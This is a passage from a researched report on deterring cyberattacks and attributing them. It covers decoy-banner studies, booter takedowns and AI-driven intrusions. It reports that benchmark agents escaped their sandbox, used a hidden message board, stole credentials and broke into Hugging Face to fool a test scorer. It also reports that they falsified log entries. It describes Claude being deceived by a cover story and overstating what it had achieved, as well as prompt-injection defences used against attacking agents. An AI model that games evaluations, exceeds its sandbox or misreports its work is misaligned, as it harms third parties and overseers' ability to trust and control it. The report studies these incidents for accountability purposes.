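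The results are weaker still outside the United States. In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (2017), Howell, Maimon and colleagues used decoys on a Chinese university's network to compare a moral appeal, a legal threat and a vague threat. They examined 478 attacks to see whether warned intruders were quicker to check who else was on the machine. Of 36 comparisons with the unwarned group, one was statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance. Some of the intruders may not have been able to read the message. An earlier thesis by Hattie Jones, using the same data, found that the moral appeal reduced the use of commands while both threats increased it.

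Surveillance can also make accountability harder. *Predictably Deterrable?* (Maimon, Testa and colleagues, 2019) found that clear signs of monitoring made intruders more likely to erase their traces. Maimon's slides on the same research, *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, report that trace-erasing commands were 2.67 times more likely on machines with both a banner and monitoring software. That figure seems to be a ratio of odds, since the share of machines with such commands rose from 57% to 78%, or about 1.4 times. The slides also report no significant difference in another group of machines. Still, the finding is another reason to keep a copy of the log outside the system.

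The largest effect in this research came from the apparent presence of an administrator, not the threat of punishment. In another of Maimon's experiments, with 251 decoy machines, those on which nobody appeared to be logged in had an average of 18.48 intrusions, compared with 4.33 when an administrator appeared to be logged in. Machines that appeared to have one or ten ordinary users logged in had more intrusions than those with nobody. An administrator can remove an intruder immediately, whereas the police might take a year to respond or never respond.

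In a trial on a Chinese university network, Fisher, Maimon and Berenblum showed intruders a banner saying that an administrator looked after the machine. CrimeSolutions rates the trial "Promising". Intruders' addresses in the banner group generated about 1.1 commands each, compared with 1.7 in the control group, and fewer of them returned. The two groups had only 40 machines in total, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result. Together with the logged-in administrator result, the trial suggests that intruders care more about interruption than about prosecution.

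### Police action against attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for around $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young gamers with little technical skill who want to knock an opponent offline, and many wrongly think the attacks are legal. They ought to be among the easier cybercriminals to deter, because most have little to gain and a police visit would be serious for a teenager living with their parents.

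Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, measured whether police action reduced the number of attacks. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured servers, so the researchers ran decoy servers that recorded the victims. They modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. Five of the periods when attacks fell significantly below this pattern matched known events. The last column below multiplies the size of each fall by its length to estimate how many weeks' worth of attacks it prevented.

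| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Seizure of Webstresser and arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
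| FBI seizes 15 domains and three operators are arrested, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The longest-lasting effect came when the owner of HackForums, a large, privately run hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised after a phone call from an FBI agent. Customers then had more trouble finding a seller, whether or not they feared arrest. In the report's terms, they had lost a chokepoint, a role payment companies have also been able to play. After PayPal closed accounts linked to vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

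Some of the matches in the table could be coincidences, because the researchers found the falls first and matched them to events afterwards, and there were many arrests, seizures and court cases in under three years. The events also overlap. Police in several countries arrested 34 people and interviewed or cautioned 101 while the HackForums effect was under way, so those arrests may have contributed to it.

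Differences between countries give some evidence about cause and effect. The Webstresser takedown had no statistically significant effect on attacks against Russian targets, which Collier and colleagues think fits Russia's approach to extradition. But when the FBI closed several booters in December 2018, attacks on Russia fell by 33% for nine weeks. Customers with no reason to fear the FBI still couldn't use the closed services. The researchers know where the victims were and assume that many attackers were in the same country. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge.

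*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the December 2018 operation using traffic data from internet providers and a major exchange point. It too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned under a new web address.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, some of whom had helped police choose the targets, estimate in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that attacks fell by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. Police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, with no clear effect on the number of attacks.

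Even the first effect, the fall in attacks after the 2022 takedown, may partly reflect the Christmas holiday. In one of the four datasets, Vu and colleagues' model associates the takedown with a fall of about 39%, but it also shows a fall of about 37% around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Another dataset shows corresponding falls of 16% and 18% for the type of attack that booters commonly use. The other two show a significant fall only in 2022, so the takedown probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound.

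The booters came back online quickly because a new web address costs very little. Just over half of those seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave did, typically within two. The returning sites struggled to regain customers and had 80–90% less traffic than the originals. The total number of attacks still recovered, as new services opened and two large booters that police had missed kept operating.

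Seizures also affected operators in ways that attack counts don't capture. Twenty-three of the 48 booters from the first wave never returned, and the operators of two of them tried to sell their code or find freelance work. People on HackForums began to discuss arrest as a real possibility, whereas five years earlier they had mostly mocked the ability of the British police. This change in beliefs seems to have driven out the less committed operators without much reducing the number of attacks.

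The US Justice Department was still seizing booters in September 2026, when it took down NightmareStresser. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the service had already lost an address in 2022 and claimed to be the longest-running of its kind. Security researchers estimated that it had more than 550,000 customers. Officials wouldn't say whether they had arrested anyone.

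### Telling people that it is illegal

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing, but that growth almost stopped while the adverts ran. In the United States, which didn't have the adverts, growth sped up. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, so it looks far more effective for the money than any of the arrests.

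This comparison rests on one country, and a larger test had mixed results. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) evaluated seven later campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. Using data on about two million attacks, they compared these countries with six similar European countries without adverts, and concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. Google shut down the Norwegian campaign early for allegedly breaking its advertising rules. Perhaps the British campaign was better or ran for longer, or perhaps something else slowed the growth of attacks in Britain.

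In an earlier Dutch trial, adverts that appealed to what friends would think, for example by pointing out that an attack ruins a game for everyone, got more engagement than other adverts. This suggests that punishment may not be the best thing to mention, although clicks don't show that anyone gave up attacking.

The NCA also set up fake booters, which collected customers' registrations and then told them that they had reached the police. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the takedown researchers, explains that the aim was to make people suspect that any new booter might belong to the police. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive about a week after their peak. The same tactic might work against AI hacking tools sold on criminal forums, but it wouldn't work on people who download a well-known model from its developer.

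### The odds of arrest

The most quoted estimate of how often cybercrime leads to an arrest comes from *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), by the American think tank Third Way. It divided American enforcement actions by reported incidents and got 0.3%. Allowing for unreported crimes, it suggested the true figure could be nearer 0.05%. If conviction is as bad for a criminal as losing $1 million, as in the earlier example of Becker's condition, a 0.3% risk deters only crimes worth less than $3,000.

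But this is a rate per incident, so it understates the risk to a criminal who commits many offences. The estimate also mixes different crimes and is several years old. It can't show the risk for a particular kind of attacker, which might be close to zero for a careful professional in a country that refuses extradition and quite high for a teenager in Britain who boasts about their attacks.

Booters are a more specific example because police have seized their customer records. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that police forces in 21 countries had data on more than three million accounts. During a week of action in April 2026, they sent over 75,000 warnings and made four arrests, or about one warning for every 40 accounts and one arrest for every 750,000. These ratios understate the risk to a regular customer,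 because some people have several accounts, others never launched an attack, and police made other arrests at other times. They still suggest that police can prosecute very few suspects even when they have a list of them.

The penalties can also look small beside the number of offences. The teenager who ran the British booter Titaniumstresser was sentenced to 24 months in custody, cut to 21 on appeal. Customers reportedly used the service for 1.7 million attacks, so the final sentence comes to about half a minute per attack. A court later ordered repayment of £69,629, or about four pence per attack.

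Longer prison sentences probably wouldn't deter attackers much. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research on ordinary crime and found much better evidence that people are deterred by the certainty of being caught than by the severity of punishment. Prison sentences are already long for many crimes, and lengthening them only adds punishment far in the future, which offenders may not take seriously as a risk. Putting more police in places with a lot of crime can make a potential offender see a higher risk of being caught at that moment.

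Making punishment more certain does not always deter people. In Hawaii, judges sent people on probation to jail for a few days, quickly and predictably, whenever they broke the rules. In a randomised trial, people in this programme were 55% less likely to be arrested for a new crime than people on normal probation. A later trial of the approach in four other states found no overall benefit. Differences in how courts ran the programme may partly explain the different results, which is discouraging for international policing.

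The booter data fit the view that the severity of punishment matters little, but they don't prove it. Titaniumstresser's operator went into custody, and Collier and colleagues found no significant fall in attacks afterwards. The main defendants in the Mirai case received probation and community service, and the vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence, yet attacks fell after both. Publicity may have mattered more than the sentence, or the falls may have been coincidental. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases.

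### Naming, charging and sanctioning state hackers

Governments can't usually arrest another government's hackers, so they name the hackers publicly, indict them in their absence or impose sanctions. The most often cited success is against Chinese theft of business secrets. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets online to help its own firms. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that the intrusions it attributed to groups based in China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016.

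Much of that decline came before the agreement, and China was also reorganising its armed forces and pursuing corrupt officials, some of whom may have been hacking for private profit. FireEye could also count only the attacks it detected. If Chinese hackers had kept attacking at the same rate but halved their chance of being detected, the recorded number would still have fallen by half. By November 2018, a senior National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China was well outside the limits of the agreement. American pressure may have changed China's methods, reduced its commercial spying for a while, or coincided with a change that was happening anyway. The evidence can't settle which, because there is no way to observe what China would have done without the 2014 indictment.

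Deterrence looks weaker in other cases. The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over attacks that included the WannaCry ransomware, and sanctioned North Korean hacking groups the following year. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. US charges have very little effect on a programmer who can't leave North Korea without permission, and further sanctions would add little to the heavy ones its government already faces.

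An American indictment makes it risky for a hacker to travel to any country that extradites people to the United States. In July 2025, Italian police at a Milan airport arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accuse of hacking for China's state security service. The risk of arrest might discourage some young programmers from hacking for a government if they want to work or take holidays abroad. Any such effect on recruitment would be hard to observe, because people who turn down jobs with intelligence services rarely say so publicly.

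Sanctions seem to work best when criminals need money from people whom the sanctioning government can punish. After the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, American victims risked breaking the law if they paid it a ransom. The group kept committing crimes, but it repeatedly changed its ransomware, apparently to hide who would receive the money. This took time, and some victims or their insurers presumably still refused to pay. The sanctions put pressure on the group more by discouraging victims from paying than by making the hackers fear punishment.

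### From human intruders to automated attacks

Prosecutors have begun to charge people with computer crimes involving AI. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for creating malware with the help of chatbots. In December 2025 Japanese police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka on suspicion of using ChatGPT to help with an attack that exposed data on about seven million customers of an internet café chain. Both lived where the police could easily arrest them. Such cases show that amateurs who use AI can still be caught, but not how many others got away with it or decided not to try.

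AI may also make it easier to leave a false trail, for example by removing the language mistakes that investigators use as clues or by imitating another group's code. Records kept by the company hosting the model can make up for this, as in the 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude. Without such records, easier disguise would lower the chance of correct attribution, which the booter and decoy studies largely take as given.

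Automation complicates the results of the decoy experiments. Intruders normally got in with software that guessed passwords, and Moneva and Leukfeldt note the criticism that the trials couldn't distinguish people from bots. In more than half of the 2,942 intrusions in Wilson's experiment, the intruder entered no commands. Some of these intruders may have been programs checking that a password worked. A banner can't deter a program that doesn't read it, so including such programs would make the effect on people look smaller than it was. It would also make the measured result a better guide to simple automated attacks.

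Similarly, after the booter takedowns, people left the sites when they saw the seizure notice, but other services and programs kept sending automatic requests. Vu and colleagues found that hundreds of these requests still arrived each day months later. One customer's software repeatedly ordered three-hour attacks from a site that now belonged to the police.

Unlike those programs, an AI agent can read the banner. In 2024 the computer scientists Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese built Mantis, a defensive system that hides instructions in the responses an attacking agent receives. It disrupted more than 95% of the automated attacks in their tests. The agents followed text they should have ignored, so the result isn't evidence of deterrence. A plain legal warning might have some effect on a model with safeguards, because it is evidence that nobody authorised the job.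 It wouldn't stop an attacker who has retrained a private model to ignore such evidence, or whose harness removes banners before the model sees them.

The one effect that Maimon and colleagues found, that a warning banner shortened intruders' visits, would matter less against a fast AI agent. Cutting a human intruder's visit from ten minutes to five may save some files. If an agent can copy the same files in 30 seconds, making it leave after five minutes saves none of them. An alert administrator would also be too slow, although defensive software could react as quickly as the agent. Using such software to make the agent leave would be a form of resilience.

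Findings about people still apply to the person who decides to launch the agent. That person may fear arrest, care what friends think or give up when a familiar service closes. But they may not be present during the attack, so a warning has to reach them before it starts. The booter studies show that this depends heavily on having a way to contact them. Police could advertise to people searching for booters and seize the sites, and they could write to 75,000 customers because those customers had registered with a service. The host of a model has a similar list of accounts, but nobody has one for a downloaded model.

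## Incident investigations: what was proved after real AI-driven attacks

Investigators rarely learn enough about an attack to check how good their early evidence was. They were able to in July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recovered detailed records, the company that had launched the agents came forward, and three outside groups published their own findings.

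### The break-in

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased research model trained to be unusually persistent. Each task identifies a flaw in a program for an agent to turn into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in isolated environments, where many could do little more than download software packages through an internal server.

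Some of the agents looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found a previously unknown flaw in the package server, reached the internet on 8 July, and collected passwords and access tokens that people had left exposed online. They took over a program on another company's cloud service and used it as a base. Between 11 and 13 July, they took under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of the company's servers.

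The damage was fairly limited. The agents copied four private code repositories and read five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models.

### What the victim could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, and already explained how the intruder got in and moved between systems. The company's AI-based monitoring had flagged the break-in. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, other security tools had also raised alerts, but the company didn't connect them during the attack, which took place mostly over a weekend.

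Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. An analyst would need more than seven working weeks to spend a minute on each. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, but together they gradually opened a way in.

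The reconstruction drew on Hugging Face's own logs and on some of the logs that the agents had left on their outside base, which the company retrieved while fighting off the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation of how it matched the two sets. The agents' logs were important because Hugging Face's own logs could have shown few of the roughly 4,900 actions, more than a quarter of the total, that took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents were inside its systems.

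Even Hugging Face's own logs were hard to read, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company eventually identified.

The count of 17,600 is also a minimum, since it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The company's assurance that it found no bulk copying in the logs it reviewed doesn't mean that nothing left its systems, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

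Hugging Face had thousands of the attacker's commands, but on 16 July it still could not say whose model had attacked it, because a command looks much the same whichever model wrote it. The company thought the agents were using a harness built for security research, but it didn't know whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one without any.

### Safeguards that blocked the investigators

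Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried hosted models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Both noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

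The company switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, so the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, never left the company's systems. An open-weight model helped to prove what closed models had done, so open weights can support accountability as well as threaten it.

The safeguards seem to have delayed Hugging Face only slightly, since it published its first findings within three days. But it is an AI company with suitable hardware and staff who know how to run a large model. A hospital would have had to find both during the emergency. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

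Providers could instead approve incident responders in advance, as Anthropic already does for some security professionals, though responders would still have to send logs containing live passwords to another company. Trusting anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would be worse, because attackers make similar claims.

### How the evidence led to OpenAI

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. The timing comes from OpenAI's own report. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, Hugging Face's co-founder and other sources put the first contact around 20 July. The FBI knew about the attack by the time OpenAI realised it was responsible.

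OpenAI found the connection to the Hugging Face break-in while investigating a different problem. On 19 July one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual requests on its research network, and responders traced them to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in. But it led responders to an account that agents had hijacked on a third company's storage service to hold their files. The files included credentials for Hugging Face.

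On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says the best detail of the affair is that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker by trying to warn the victim.

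The three matches are not equally strong. Some of the credentials that the agents used were publicly available online, where another intruder could have found them, and anyone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted a server name. It would be much harder to explain how both companies found the same hijacked storage account if OpenAI's agents were not responsible. OpenAI could also check the conclusion directly against the agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions. The attacker and the victim compared their evidence, so they had more to go on than the defender in Baliga and colleagues' model, who has only an imperfect signal.

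This depended a good deal on luck. It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed the server name, or whether anyone there recognised it before OpenAI called. OpenAI's investigation began only because other agents caused trouble six days after the attack ended. Otherwise, the FBI might still have traced the attack to OpenAI through the storage account or the cloud service that the attacking agents used as a base, but probably not within a week.

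### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI then let outsiders examine its evidence. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI has since agreed to let several evaluators work inside the company more regularly.

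The agents had used the package server as a message board. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from it, most of them fragments of files. The entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files once reassembled. The investigators also had about 1,300 agent transcripts and talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

For the first two visits, OpenAI picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. That is a weak basis for an independent inquiry, because the company under investigation decided what was relevant. Wijk and colleagues complained about gaps in the data, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

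To test how complete this collection was, they then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimate that their agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit more than 90% of it, since many had small gaps. A sample of 100 can't give a precise figure, but it does test completeness, which can't be done from a log alone.

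About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

The three investigators could not read all this material, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The AI analysts wrote well over 1,000 pages. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, often missed what was most important, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

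Wijk and colleagues say that without AI, a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in six days. But using AI also means that the published account of what the agents did depends partly on an AI model's analysis. A court would want to know whether a person had checked each finding against the original records, and the answer varies by finding.

OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wanted to quote more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30, so they had to paraphrase some of the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they mark in the text.

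Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by the conclusions.

The agreed scope was seven questions, nearly all about how the agents had behaved. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its plans for improvement, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The excluded topics matter most for deciding how far the company was to blame. The public has had to rely for information about them mainly on OpenAI's own report, on journalists, and now on whatever emerges from California's lawsuit against the company.

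### What the operator's records added

To Hugging Face, the attack looked like the work of one very active intruder, which its timeline calls "the agent". But Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some gave out assignments and others passed them on.

The apparent motive also changed. Hugging Face inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A list of correct answers would have helped them little, because many were already sure that their task was impossible, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its flaws cannot be exploited in the intended way.

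This makes no practical difference to Hugging Face, which has to replace a stolen credential whatever the thief wanted it for, but it matters more for judging OpenAI. The transcripts show that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw. This supports OpenAI's claim that nobody there had ordered a break-in, which outsiders would otherwise have had to take on trust.

An investigator with only the attacker's files could reasonably have suspected a spy agency. Security researchers retrieved 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories over about eight and a half hours. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, they report finding tools for a much wider search than the test could explain, and conclude that nothing in the files distinguishes these agents from an attacker with broader aims.

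Schneier thinks the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. That is a fair point, and attribution would also have been harder, because American officials would have had little reason to trust the company's explanation that its agents had been cheating on a test, even if it was true.

### Evidence in public view

Other outsiders found a surprising amount without OpenAI's help. On 11 September, three people at a start-up called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While investigating, they found a series of shortened web links that contained pieces of code. One script they pieced together scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's package server.

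They and several colleagues collected millions of links and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of the attack. Their report, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, came out on 25 September. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings, but it hadn't known about this set of links, which had been open to anyone for over two months. The links contained access keys that Hugging Face had cancelled in July, which shows why it is safer for a victim to replace every credential an intruder might have seen than to wait for proof of theft.

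The same material connected OpenAI's server with Hugging Face's network, so it could in principle have led someone to OpenAI even if the company had kept quiet. But the researchers had a big advantage because they already knew which attack had happened and who was behind it. In July, someone would have had to notice a few strange links among millions and guess what they were.

Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), another Reuters story. OpenAI's August report mentions agents using exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, but says there is no evidence that the activity on 26 May, the most serious it describes, was connected with the July attack. Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July, so it doesn't cover earlier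 events.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Nobody was trying to hide OpenAI's involvement in the Hugging Face case, so a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 better shows what a provider can prove about a customer who is hiding. Anthropic concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

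Anthropic could see more than any of the victims. It had the accounts, the instructions and the commands Claude produced for each target, so it could connect attacks that the targets would have had little reason to link. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that people had made a few important decisions in each attack. It could also read the cover story the operators gave Claude, which was that they worked for a security firm and were carrying out legitimate tests.

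Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, spent about ten days working out how far it went, closed accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It announced the campaign publicly about two months after discovering it but didn't give a start date, so the announcement doesn't show how long the group had gone unnoticed.

A provider's records, unlike a victim's, also include the model's reports of what it achieved, which can be false. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anyone relying on these reports would have counted successes that never happened. To know what an attacker took, an investigator has to look at the target's systems.

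The attribution to China had a mixed reception. A committee of the US House of Representatives took it seriously enough to ask Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Several security researchers complained that the report left out the technical traces that investigators normally share, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious software, so nobody else could check it. The conclusion may still be right, and publishing the traces might have helped the group hide better next time. But nobody can tell from a log of requests to Claude who employs the person typing them, so Anthropic must have had other reasons for blaming a state, most of which it didn't publish.

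OpenAI's admission was easier to believe because it went against the company's interests and the victim had matching evidence. Anthropic accused someone else, and the case also made the company look vigilant. I would still give Anthropic's conclusion considerable weight, but less than one that an outsider had been able to test.

Investigators can sometimes work out what happened without the provider's help if an attacker is careless. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a single operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Gambit Security reconstructed the attack from materials it recovered from the attacker. The best evidence came from the attacker's side, as it did with the logs from the agents' base in the Hugging Face case.

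### When nobody knows which model it was

Victims will often have less evidence. On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an intruder who got in through a flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing and running code. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the intruder stole two cloud credentials, used them from 11 internet addresses, and copied a database, all in under an hour. Sysdig judged that an AI agent had led everything after the initial entry.

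Investigators may be able to tell from the way an intruder works that it is probably an AI, but they can't tell from addresses, stolen credentials and a copied database which model it was or who launched it. Too little about the case is documented to show how far a determined investigation could get, but it does show a typical starting point, much like Hugging Face's position on 16 July.

### What would have been left without each source

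Three things helped the Hugging Face investigators in different ways: the logs had survived, the model ran on its developer's own computers, and the developer was willing to help.

Without the logs from the agents' base, Hugging Face could still have worked out from its own records how the intruder got in and roughly what it took, which is what the company needed to know for repairs. It would have lost much of the record of the first two days and had more trouble making sense of the rest. A victim would be in this position if the attackers wiped their base or used one the victim couldn't reach. The agents tried to delete some of their traces but left many behind.

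If OpenAI had refused to cooperate, investigators could probably still have identified it eventually. Hugging Face had the server name and the storage account, the FBI had the case, and the shortened links contained evidence that investigators could have found. But this would have taken longer, and OpenAI could have disputed the conclusion. The number of agents, their instructions and why they acted as they did would have stayed unknown unless a court forced the company to hand over its records.

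The hardest case is an attacker running a downloaded model on private computers. Suppose a criminal had carried out the same break-in with GLM-5.2. Hugging Face could have recovered much the same commands if the criminal had been equally careless about the base. But no AI company would have had transcripts to share or a monitoring alert to follow up, and no responder would have called to offer help with the stolen passwords. Investigators would have been left with the usual leads, such as rented servers and payments, and a criminal would have tried harder than OpenAI's agents to avoid leaving a server name behind.

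A hosted model used by an outside customer is an intermediate case, as the 2025 campaign shows. The provider can establish what the customer asked for, but the customer may have registered under a false name. Linking the account to a person or a government still takes ordinary intelligence work.

### Knowing what happened and stopping the next attack

OpenAI had investigated its agents twice before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, responders found that somebody had taken control of it and took it offline the same day.

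OpenAI had therefore reconstructed the incident fairly well and knew whose agents were responsible. It fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to send each other messages and got onto the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of its response had not understood why the agents' communication mattered. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

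The failure counts against the idea that proof leads to better behaviour. Nobody was hiding anything from OpenAI, and it had a strong motive to avoid a public disaster. It still treated each incident as a flaw to patch, when the larger danger was that persistent agents would keep looking for new flaws. An outside inspector with the same alerts might have insisted on stopping the tests, but only someone with the power to stop them could have acted on the evidence in time.

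Hugging Face, by contrast, could do most of what it needed to do without knowing who had attacked it. By 16 July it had closed the paths the intruder used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew about, and changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

But Hugging Face could not stop the attack at its source, so attribution still had some preventive value. In the week before OpenAI knew the agents were its own, agents kept working inside OpenAI's research network. On 19 July some of them, running on another unreleased model, regained control of the package server with a secret key that earlier agents had stolen and left in its storage. Earlier attribution would at least have given OpenAI a reason to look inside that network.

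OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It blocked the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still in use. OpenAI could shut the models down because they were on its own computers, though it still missed one at first.

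## Law and liability: who can be made to answer

OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its records showed how. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had still filed no criminal charges by 13 October 2026. A legal case also requires showing that someone broke a legal duty, which under most laws depends on what that person intended, knew or neglected. Logs that would be enough to convict an attacker may therefore be no use in a case against the company that supplied the model.

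### The attacker

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Nearly any computer on the internet counts as protected. A criminal who points an agent at a hospital's network plainly intends the access, so using AI is no more of a defence than using a program that guesses passwords. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish cite the 1991 case in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions. In June 2026 President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

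The victim's logs can show the access, and a client's signed permission would show that somebody had authorised it. If the attacker used a hosted model, the provider's log of requests is good evidence of intent, and payment records may link the account to a name. If the attacker downloaded the model, the instructions may exist only on the attacker's computer. Investigators then have to identify the attacker some other way before they can seize the best evidence of intent.

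A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim usually has to be only more likely true than not. A victim whose claim is 70% likely to be true could in principle win damages from someone whom a jury would acquit, but few hackers could pay the damages.

### The organisation whose agent broke in

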